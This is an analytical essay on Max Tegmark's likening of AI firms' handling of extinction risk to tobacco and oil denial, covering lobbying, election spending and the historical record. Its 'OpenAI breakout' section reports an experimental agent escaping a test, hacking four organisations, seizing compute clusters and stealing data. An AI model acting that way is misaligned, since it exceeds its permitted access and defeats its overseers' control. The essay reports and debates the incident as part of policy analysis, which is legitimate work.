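# Max Tegmark's comparison of AI industry risk dismissal with tobacco and fossil-fuel denial

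## What Tegmark has said, and where

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued since at least 2022 that artificial intelligence companies are holding off regulation of a dangerous product, much as tobacco and oil companies once did. The main danger he sees is human extinction. He has made the comparison on podcasts, to a newspaper and on stage at Davos, though the things he compares have varied.

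Tegmark grew up in Sweden and spent about 25 years on cosmology before turning his research group to machine learning around 2016. Wiblin and Harris (2022), introducing a podcast interview with him, trace his public role in AI to a New Year's resolution in January 2015 not to complain about a problem unless he also put time into it. He has put most of that time into the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he co-founded in 2014 that works on AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. FLI brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and Tegmark oversaw $9 million in safety research grants that Elon Musk paid for. The institute is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

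Tegmark uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than humans at essentially every task. He expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be short, because a machine that can do every job can also improve AI. The extinction risk is that humans lose control of such a system and die out as a result. As an example of extinction without malice, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, points to the West African black rhino, which people wiped out without hating rhinos, because they had other plans for its habitat and horns. Others share his worry. Brookings recounts that two months after the pause letter, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

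### The 2022 argument

Tegmark gave the fullest version of the comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, which the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours published on 1 July 2022, eight months before the pause letter. He told Wiblin that slowing progress in AI capability was not feasible but speeding up safety research was, so he did not originally use the comparison to argue for a moratorium.

The argument grew out of the technical problem of AI alignment. Engineers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some goal, and they call it aligned when it pursues what its owner wants. Tegmark illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible, and arrives covered in vomit with helicopters in pursuit. Even if engineers solve this problem completely, a machine that reliably obeys its owner can still do harm if the owner's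 aims are bad, so the owner has to be aligned too. Tegmark calls this larger problem multiscale alignment, a phrase he credits to his friend Andrew Critch. It means arranging the incentives of every person, company and government so that they fit the wellbeing of humanity as a whole.

Tegmark says societies have long found ways to align their members' behaviour with the common good. Evolution favoured tribes whose members would stop to help a baby. People gossip about the man who never pays at the pub, and imprison the one who kills somebody in a bar fight. Laws do the same for companies by making harm less profitable, so regulation shapes a company's behaviour roughly as training shapes a machine's.

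All of this depends on the government being stronger than the company, and Tegmark thinks it was not in his two examples. Tobacco companies, he said, grew so rich that they "hacked the system that was supposed to align them". Tegmark uses the usual term for this, regulatory capture, to mean that an industry gains control over the rules restraining it and weakens them. He said oil companies, which had long known that their profits and the public good might conflict, did the same by hiring very good lawyers and spending heavily on manufactured doubt, a paid effort to delay regulation by making strong evidence of harm look uncertain.

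The 2022 argument has two versions for AI. In the first, an AI system smarter than its human overseers would be in the tobacco company's position to an even greater degree, because its regulator would again be the weaker party. In the second, which is the one people remember, the danger is the company that first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That company might follow the example of tobacco and oil companies and take over the government that should police it.

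Tegmark said that something like this had already begun. He drew on *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla that compares Big Tech's funding of academics with Big Tobacco's. He retold its opening thought experiment, in which the keynote speaker on smoking at a large public health conference has undisclosed tobacco money and Philip Morris runs a booth in the hall. Nobody in public health would accept this. Yet at NeurIPS, the biggest AI conference of the year, researchers with undisclosed grants from technology companies speak on AI ethics, and Google and Facebook have booths.

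Tegmark also told Wiblin that the industry had started to push back since the Asilomar meeting, and that technology companies now had more lobbyists in Washington and Brussels than oil companies did. People kept telling him that it was fine to talk about safe self-driving cars but that he should drop superintelligence. Lobbyists, he said, were trying to exempt general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 from the European Union's draft AI Act. Responsibility would then fall on the European businesses that used these systems, even though they could not know what was inside them. Tegmark had recently gone to the European Parliament to argue against the exemption.

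The exemption is the strongest evidence here, because it concerned legal text and would have shifted duties away from the companies building the models. Conference sponsorship shows that a field depends on company money, but not that anyone distorted a finding. Some of the people who told Tegmark to drop superintelligence may just have thought it far-fetched, as many AI researchers did in 2022.

Tegmark said in the interview that tobacco companies eventually admitted that smoking causes lung cancer, changed their talking points and went on selling cigarettes. He thought Big Tech had similarly welcomed research on making machines obey the companies that build them, while fighting laws that would bind those companies. If he is right, the comparison can apply even to companies that do not deny the danger of AI, which matters because the industry's executives often warn about it in public.

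Wiblin objected that if AI turns out to be as important as Tegmark thinks, everyone at Google, including shareholders, has an interest in it going well. This objection applies much less to cigarettes. Tegmark answered that everyone on Easter Island had an interest in survival too, but, as he tells it, they still cut down all the trees. He then discussed situations from game theory in which each party follows its own incentives and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. So in 2022 he was already describing a trap that no party can escape by acting alone, but his main example was the nuclear arms race rather than the tobacco trade.

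### Spring 2023: the asteroid essay and Lever Time

On 25 April 2023, a month after the pause letter, TIME published Tegmark's essay on *Don't Look Up*. In the 2021 satire, scientists have a workable plan to deflect an object on course for Earth, but they lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and people who deny that the object exists. The film-makers had climate change in mind, but Tegmark thought the story fitted AI even better. He compared common responses to superintelligence to lines from the script: there is no asteroid, it won't hit us for a long time, and talking about it distracts from more pressing problems.

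Tegmark named neither tobacco nor oil companies as a precedent in this essay, though people sometimes group it with the tobacco comparison. The two do overlap, since he wrote that technology companies logically fear regulation and that AI researchers fear funding cuts, and he quoted Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He mentioned fossil fuels only in passing, in a list of dangers people find hard to fear because they have never lived through them. The closest he came to mentioning tobacco was a link to the Abdalla paper, on the word "directly" in a sentence about researchers taking Big Tech money.

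Tegmark's accusation had also changed. In 2022 he had accused a rich industry of capturing its regulator. In the essay, the deniers included journalists, politicians and even AI safety researchers, and he offered innocent explanations as well as financial ones, such as the difficulty people have in forecasting exponential change. He made a point of praising company leaders who had spoken up, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us". He thought such leaders kept going because they were in a race and no company could pause alone.

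Tegmark returned to tobacco by name soon afterwards on Lever Time, a podcast from the investigative outlet The Lever. The host, David Sirota, who had helped to create *Don't Look Up*, asked him about the essay and whether AI had escaped regulation because it is so hard to define. Tegmark called this a favourite excuse of lobbyists. He instead attributed the lack of regulation to technology moving faster than policymakers are used to moving, and to companies lobbying, as any company would. He said tobacco companies had resisted regulation too, and that one can't blame firms for defending their interests. In the free episode, the comparison lasts only a sentence or so, and he didn't mention oil or accuse anyone of manufacturing doubt about the science.

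Sirota made a more sweeping comparison than Tegmark did. After the recording, Tegmark sent him the Abdalla paper, and Sirota wrote in *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* that technology companies were copying cigarette makers' strategy to keep lawmakers from acting on the dangers of AI. Jacobin ran a version with the same argument, titled *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook*. Both headlines go further than anything Tegmark said on the programme. The Abdallas had examined who pays for research on AI ethics, and it was Tegmark, and then Sirota, who linked this to extinction.

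### From Seoul to Davos, and after

In a Guardian interview at the May 2024 international AI summit of governments and companies in Seoul, Tegmark accused big technology companies of slowing regulation by deflecting attention from the threat to human existence (Times News, 2024). He compared this to smoking, where decades passed between the first research on lung cancer and serious rules. He also said that AI that can pass for a human in conversation is a warning, just as Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor in 1942 was a warning of nuclear weapons to come. In Seoul he used the tobacco comparison mainly to accuse companies of distraction, a charge he had already made in 2022 as part of a larger argument about capture.

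Over the next year and a half, Tegmark's comparisons shifted towards other industries. In October 2025 FLI organised a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included several Nobel laureates and well-known celebrities, according to The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). Tegmark defended the statement in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He opened with medicines, cars and aircraft, whose makers have to satisfy independent experts before they can sell them. Ball thought drug approval was a poor analogy for AI, and doubted that anyone could write a law against superintelligence without also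 banning useful systems.

Tegmark brought up tobacco again on 22 January 2026, at a World Economic Forum town hall in Davos. When the moderator asked why talk of AI safety had gone out of fashion, he blamed money. He said it paid for lobbying that played down safety and had also made some of his own colleagues go quiet about risk, something he had seen before with "the tobacco industry and so many other industries". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), he also cited other precedents, including the American car industry's campaign against seatbelts, and said that any industry's knee-jerk reaction was to resist regulation at first. After another panellist brought up climate change, the discussion turned to the energy that data centres use. Tegmark agreed that the energy problem was real but drew no parallel with the conduct of oil companies.

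In July 2026, Tegmark made his case on the news programme Democracy Now! without the tobacco comparison. He was there to discuss OpenAI's recent disclosure that an experimental agent had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies. In the interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he still complained about AI lobbyists, whose warnings about China he regards as a talking point, but he drew his comparisons with drug companies and restaurants. This doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind. A campaigner who senses public support may well prefer to talk about medicines, which show what rules could look like, than about tobacco, which helps explain why rules are missing.

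Tegmark named oil companies as a parallel in the 2022 interview but not in the TIME essay, on Lever Time, at Davos or on Democracy Now!, so the fossil-fuel half of the comparison rests on that interview. He had accused oil companies in particular of manufacturing doubt. Without that accusation, his charge against the AI companies is mainly about lobbying, distraction and money for research, and a defender can't answer it simply by pointing out that the companies' executives admit the risk.

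### Four claims inside one comparison

Tegmark tends to run several claims together, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

1. AI companies delay regulation. He said this in 2022 and again on Lever Time, and it requires only that companies lobby against binding rules with some success.
2. They redirect attention from extinction towards harms that threaten their business less. This was the main charge in Seoul. It is harder to establish, because it depends on why the subject changed as well as on the fact that it did.
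3. Their money influences researchers, either in what they study or in what they are willing to say aloud. The Abdalla paper and the Davos remarks both bear on this one.
4. Competition traps the people in charge, so that even an executive who fears the technology keeps building it. Tegmark usually explains this with arms races and overfishing, and it would hold even if nobody had ever hired a lobbyist.

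## Doubt and delay: the tobacco and oil record set against AI

A company can fight regulation without misleading anyone about its product, but tobacco and oil companies became notorious for how they talked about the science. A complete case of manufactured doubt has four parts: strong evidence shows that a product does harm, people inside the company know it, the company denies it in public, and the denial delays regulation.

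### Tobacco

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill (1950) cited these figures at the start of *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, in the British Medical Journal (BMJ), and set out to explain the rise. They used a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, counts five such studies linking smoking to lung cancer published within nine months in 1950. The best-known American one, by Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham, appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). Thun writes that, by modern methods, the British data give smokers about 14 times the risk of people who never smoked, and the American data nearly 7 times. He considers both figures too high to dismiss as bias.

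Most doctors weren't convinced at first. Many of them smoked, as did Doll and Hill, who had expected road tar and car exhaust to be the cause. Graham was a heavy smoker too, and had doubted that the study was worth doing. He quit smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957. Thun says colleagues saw the 1950 results as provocative rather than conclusive, and researchers started much larger studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. These soon confirmed the link and added heart disease and stroke to the list of harms.

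The chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December 1953 to organise their response, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to keep repeating that nobody had proved smoking causes disease. They announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. *TIRC Announced*, a document in the archive of tobacco industry papers, reproduces the text, which opens with "experiments with mice" and a "theory" about smoking rather than with the studies of human patients. The companies then assured readers that their products were not harmful to health and promised to support research into the question.

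While tobacco companies denied that smoking caused lung cancer, some of their own scientists already thought otherwise. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco visited experts inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one believed smoking caused the disease. An industry lawyer later said that many officials in 1953 had expected the claims to prove false, so the first denials may have been partly sincere, though this excuse got weaker every year. In 1969 somebody at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, wrote the memo that gave the strategy its motto, "Doubt is our product". Trinity College's *Fake News* describes how the industry spent millions on research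 and found a few sceptical scientists, mostly from outside medicine, to make a question that medical researchers had settled look controversial.

On 11 January 1964 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, published an advisory committee's report concluding that cigarette smoking contributed substantially to deaths from certain diseases. Congress passed a law in 1965 requiring warnings on packets, and another in 1970 banning cigarette advertising on television and radio. In 1998 the chairman of Philip Morris still said he did not know whether anyone dies from smoking.

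The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that for more than 50 years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. But she found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009. Extracts from its ruling in the legal database Tobacco Control Laws, under *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), include an example of direct evidence of deception. In 1971 the president of Philip Morris denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had told him otherwise. Such evidence was rare, and even with decades of internal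 papers, Kessler relied mostly on circumstantial evidence of what the executives knew.

### Oil

The best-documented oil company is Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. In 2015 journalists uncovered internal papers showing that Exxon scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Science, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's scientists had been.

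Supran and colleagues reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications and found 12 with usable projections of future temperature. These gave 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had produced 12 of the 16 with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside researchers. The team then compared the rate of warming in each projection with the rate that followed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because a good climate model can still give wrong results if its emissions inputs are wrong, they also ran a second test that adjusted for how strongly greenhouse gases and other human influences had actually affected the climate.

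Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Counting each graph or table once, instead of counting every emissions scenario separately, raises the share to as high as 83%. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from the same era. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with the observations and zero means no better than assuming no change in temperature. Exxon's own models averaged 72% or 75%, depending on the test, compared with 69% for the independent projections.

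The company's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on sheer speculation, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent". ExxonMobil also told the public that scientists in the 1970s had worried about global cooling, but in 1977 an Exxon scientist had shown management a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

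The study has some limits. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed publications, so the company was contradicting its own science more than hiding it. Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, though the temperature comparison doesn't depend on their views. An executive in 1982 could not have known that the projections would prove right, but he could have known that his own experts agreed with outside scientists and that none of them expected no warming.

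Supran and colleagues did not measure how much the denial delayed regulation. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, but voters liked cheap fuel and politicians feared foreign competition, which would have made ratification difficult even without the denial. There is therefore very strong evidence of what one oil company knew and said, but weaker evidence that this made a difference.

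### Tegmark's dates

Tegmark tells the tobacco story loosely. In a 2022 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, he said the first article appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in the 1950s, and that twenty years later the whole idea was "largely silenced and marginalized". The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024) reports that in Seoul he dated the first articles to 1955 and said regulation took until 1980.

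The first date should be 1950. *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a recent review, also dates the first solid evidence linking smoking to lung cancer to that year. The five studies published then appeared in JAMA, the BMJ and Cancer Research, and none appeared in the New England Journal. Twenty years later, nobody had silenced the idea. The Surgeon General had endorsed it, and every American cigarette packet carried a warning. No landmark in American tobacco law dates from 1980.

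With the dates corrected, the gap between the first strong studies and the first federal law is about 15 years, not 25. Tegmark's main point still holds, because 15 years is very slow for a product that was killing so many people, and the companies kept denying the harm for decades after the law passed.

The correction does more to weaken Tegmark's explanation for the delay. He told the Guardian that regulation took so long because the industry made a huge push to distract people. But the tobacco industry's campaign began more than three years after the first studies of 1950, and until then resistance came largely from doctors and scientists who smoked and distrusted an unfamiliar method. Similarly, AI researchers who enjoy the technology and work with it every day may find extinction hard to believe even if no company has persuaded them to doubt it.

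### Counted deaths and forecast extinction

In 1950 anyone could look up how many people had died of lung cancer, but the extinction risk from AI is a forecast. Nobody has yet died because humans lost control of a superintelligence, and no one would survive an extinction to count the deaths.

Global warming was also a forecast when Exxon's scientists first raised it. They expected the human effect on temperature to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it. For almost two decades, Exxon's executives were in roughly the same position as AI executives today, with experts warning them of a serious harm that nobody could yet detect in the data. This makes oil a better precedent for AI than tobacco, although Tegmark mentions oil much less often.

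The main weakness of the oil precedent is that its forecasts rest on a different kind of evidence from those about AI. Exxon's scientists used the physics of carbon dioxide to predict a temperature for each decade, and independent groups got nearly the same numbers from their own models. Nobody has a comparable model of human extinction by AI, so people rely on expert opinion. In his *Don't Look Up* essay, Tegmark (2023) cited a survey finding that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more.

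That so many people in a profession think this about their own work is remarkable, and a good reason not to treat the worry as a fringe view. But their answers are much weaker evidence than a fourteenfold difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers. Each answer is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. Knowing how to train an AI system also doesn't make someone good at predicting what companies and governments will do with it over decades. Answers can shift with the wording of the question, such as whether it sets a time limit or treats permanent loss of control as equivalent to extinction. Half the researchers said 10% or more and half said less, so the survey does not show a consensus like the one the Surgeon General could report in 1964.

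### The OpenAI breakout

The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is more concrete. Tegmark said on Democracy Now! that an experimental agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, spent four and a half days on a task before it worked out that the best way to finish was to hack out of OpenAI and onto the open internet. He said it then broke into four other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where it took over several computer clusters and stole data. Tegmark accepted that the incident hadn't caused enormous harm but called it a "canary in the coal mine".

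In a debate filmed for the New York Post, Tegmark saw the breakout as a case of rogue AI, while the computer scientist Oren Etzioni attributed it to human error, as Etzioni recounts in *Etzioni on AI* (2026). They agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

Both explanations can be true, because people may have left a gap in the test's security and the agent still had to find and use it. But they imply different remedies. If human error is the only cause, better security should fix the problem. If Tegmark is right, more capable agents will keep finding gaps, because breaking out is sometimes a good way to complete a task, and engineers will eventually miss a gap that matters.

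Either way, the breakout supports one step in the argument for extinction risk. People who fear losing control of AI have long predicted that a system pursuing a goal would get round restraints, and this one did. It tells us much less about the later steps, such as whether people could still stop a far more capable system, or whether such a system would do anything that threatened everyone. Tegmark had used the same image before, and the Guardian reported in 2024 that he called the launch of GPT-4 the canary in the coalmine. Miners trusted canaries because they knew from experience what gas did to the birds and to people. Nobody has that experience with AI, so it would help to know in advance which events should make us less worried as well as more.

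### Private worry and public denial

Accusing an AI company of manufacturing doubt would also require evidence that its leaders privately accepted a risk they publicly denied. The best evidence would be an internal estimate of extinction risk that contradicted the company's public statements. In 1982, Exxon circulated a similar document to its managers, a briefing marked as proprietary that included a graph of future warming.

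Tegmark offered no such document in Seoul. He told the Guardian that "a lot of tech CEOs, at least in private" were "freaking out". He knows many people in the industry and may well be right, but he didn't name the executives, so readers can't check his account. Executives can also be frightened without knowing that their product does harm. Teague had read 78 papers on smoking and cancer, while a frightened AI executive may have only the same uncertain forecasts as everyone else.

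The charge that the companies privately know of the risks remains unproven until somebody produces a document that supports it. A lack of documents wouldn't clear them, though, since Exxon's warnings from the 1970s only became widely known in 2015.

It is also unclear which executives the charge would fit. Many heads of AI companies have publicly warned about extinction, so it is hard to accuse them of denying the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are better candidates. Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Likening them to the tobacco executives would require showing that they privately believed something else, and the simpler explanation is that they meant what they said.

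Publicly admitting a risk doesn't rule out deception either. The tobacco companies told the appeals court that they had "admitted for years" that smoking causes lung cancer, but the court let stand Kessler's finding that their basic position had hardly changed since the 1950s. An AI company could likewise acknowledge extinction risk in general while misleading people about a particular product, though accusing it of that would be different from accusing it of denying the risk.

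Technology companies sometimes argue as the tobacco companies did. In a lawsuit accusing Meta and YouTube of designing addictive products, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, argues that AI executives take the opposite approach to the risk of extinction and don't ask for more evidence first. If that is right, the charge of manufactured doubt fits social media better than superintelligence.

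### Acting before the proof

Tegmark has a good answer to people who want to wait for evidence as strong as the evidence on smoking. In 2022 Wiblin asked him whether companies' ordinary efforts to make AI do what they want might be enough to keep it safe. Tegmark put the chance below 50%, but said that even at 50% there would be an equal chance that "we're unlucky and are walking towards a cliff", and that not knowing which was itself a reason to work on safety.

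He was arguing for research, but the reasoning also applies to regulation. People deciding whether to smoke after 1964 could learn from the deaths of earlier smokers. On Democracy Now! Tegmark mentioned thalidomide, a medicine that caused severe birth defects, and said that regulating the industry had fixed the problem. In both cases governments learned from the victims and wrote better rules for people who came later. Nobody could do this after an extinction, so a government that insisted on seeing the harm first would never act.

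Without a limit, this argument would justify strict rules against any disaster somebody can imagine, and the limit has to come from an estimate of how likely the disaster is. A 10% chance of extinction would justify very costly precautions even if the figure were only roughly right, but a one-in-a-billion chance would not. The survey of researchers therefore matters more to the case for precaution than to the comparison with tobacco.

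Anyone who argues for precaution in this way also gives up part of the comparison. The complaint against the tobacco companies is that they tried to discredit strong evidence, while the complaint about AI is that conclusive evidence may come too late to use. Until it comes, even someone who runs an AI company can honestly doubt the extinction risk. Tegmark can still accuse the companies of delay, but he has to show that they worked against rules a cautious government would otherwise have adopted.

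## Lobbying, distraction and the companies that warn

Governments have proposed binding rules for AI several times since 2022. Companies' responses to those proposals are a better test of Tegmark's charge of delay than any of their executives' statements about extinction.

### Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 does not include the exemption for general-purpose systems that Tegmark fought in Brussels. He had warned that the Act would be "the laughingstock of the AI community" if it left those systems out, as Wiblin and Harris record, and he was pleased that France had just come out against the loophole. The Act requires the companies that build general-purpose models to document each model and give the businesses that build on it the information they need. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and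 report serious incidents.

The outcome was close, though, because in November 2023 France changed sides and joined Germany and Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The French and German governments hoped their young AI companies would catch up with the Americans, so they had their own reasons to want weak rules. Tegmark was right that companies were lobbying against the law, but their lobbying failed this time. American smokers waited about 15 years for a warning on cigarette packets, whereas the EU adopted the Act less than two years after ChatGPT came out.

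Companies did better in California, where Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The journalist Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, calls the bill the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Lovely thinks he gave in to political and industry pressure. California passed a milder law the next year, so if the companies' opposition did cause the veto, it delayed regulation by about a year and made the rules weaker.

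Tegmark's 2022 claim that technology companies had more lobbyists than oil companies is harder to check, but the number of people lobbying on AI has certainly grown. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted the federal lobbyists whose disclosure forms mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. The total rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. AI would have ranked fourth among the broad issues that lobbyists report, ahead of energy and nuclear power, although the categories don't match exactly.

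The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the tax software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Oil companies have an interest too. ExxonMobil belongs to a coalition with Meta, Microsoft and Google that promotes building AI infrastructure.

Tanglis and O'Grady write that this lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their figures can't show that, because they count lobbyists who support a bill together with those who oppose it, and include anyone who mentions AI even once while lobbying for a hospital. Congress also rejected a measure the industry wanted in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz's proposal to bar states from regulating AI. President Trump then tried to do much the same by executive order.

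### The election money

In August 2025 some of the industry's richest people set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Build American AI, an offshoot that doesn't have to name its donors, planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Meta set up a separate super PAC for state elections.

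Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions more to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift for other work can free up other donors' money for campaigning.

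The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

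Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay in a competitive general election race, and she lost in November. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, found that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates. By then Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, a spokesman for Conway had said that Conway regretted giving, and Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

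Leading the Future clearly meant to do what Tegmark accuses the industry of doing. It raised a huge sum to frighten politicians away from regulation and targeted the politician who wrote a safety law. But it has had little success in capturing politicians so far. The results also don't show that voters share Tegmark's fear of extinction, because they were mostly angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Unusually for an industry campaign, one leading company is funding the opposition.

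FLI also lobbies and campaigns, with money from people who got rich in technology. Besides Musk's research grants, Tegmark has overseen $25 million in grants from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021, Buterin also gave FLI cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Musk has since founded his own AI company, xAI.

Tegmark told Wiblin that donors who made their money in Big Tech tend to prefer funding research on making machines obey their owners over work on restraining companies. Musk's grants funded technical safety research, so they fit this description fairly well. FLI has since campaigned for rules that would bind Musk's company along with the others, which suggests that Musk, an early donor, does not control it.

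### Two claims of distraction

In Seoul, Tegmark complained about the summit's agenda. At the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with extreme dangers. At the Seoul summit six months later, only one of three high-level groups dealt directly with safety, and it covered everything from privacy breaches and job losses to catastrophe. Tegmark told The Guardian that this was "exactly what I predicted would happen from industry lobbying".

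Tegmark's prediction came true, but that doesn't prove lobbying was the cause, and he named no company that had asked for the change. Governments set the agenda for these summits. South Korea wanted to discuss innovation and inclusion as well as safety, and a country trying to build an AI industry might want that without being lobbied.

Tegmark accepts that AI already does harm, including to marginalised groups, and he thinks governments can deal with both these harms and the risk of extinction. He compared focusing only on present harms to ignoring climate change because a hurricane is coming this year. The comparison works for people who accept both dangers and are deciding what to do first. It won't persuade his critics, because most of them doubt that extinction is a real danger at all.

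Those critics accuse AI companies of playing up extinction to protect their profits, whereas Tegmark accuses them of playing down risk for the same reason. AlgorithmWatch points out that when executives began to talk about extinction in 2023, politicians were working on discrimination and deepfakes, and the AI Act threatened the companies' profits. Musk signed the pause letter and carried on building AI. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. AlgorithmWatch doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks they kept warning about extinction because they noticed that it worked.

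This account does not explain the letter well, because the letter came from FLI. The year before, Tegmark had asked the European Parliament to close the AI Act's largest exemption, which nobody trying to protect the companies from the Act would have done. The account fits some executives better than it fits the people who did most to spread the warning.

The technology critic Paris Marx thinks the motive is publicity. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories of rogue agents get press coverage and impress investors, while the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". But Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, so he had little reason to advertise for either company.

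Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, also likens AI companies to tobacco companies, but for almost the opposite reason. Tegmark thinks the industry plays down how powerful its machines may become, while Guest warns against myths that computers are intelligent. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) accuses AI companies of knowingly misleading the public to sell their products and of paying for research that serves their interests. It cites the same paper by the Abdallas that Tegmark recommends. The evidence about research funding can't show which of them is right, because a company can pay academics to exaggerate a product or to make it sound harmless.

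There is little sign that talk of extinction has pushed out concern about present harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, signed after months of headlines about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. Google searches for well-known critics of present harms, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, stayed about the same or rose after those headlines. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned such harms. In October 2026, when warnings of extinction were more prominent than ever, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

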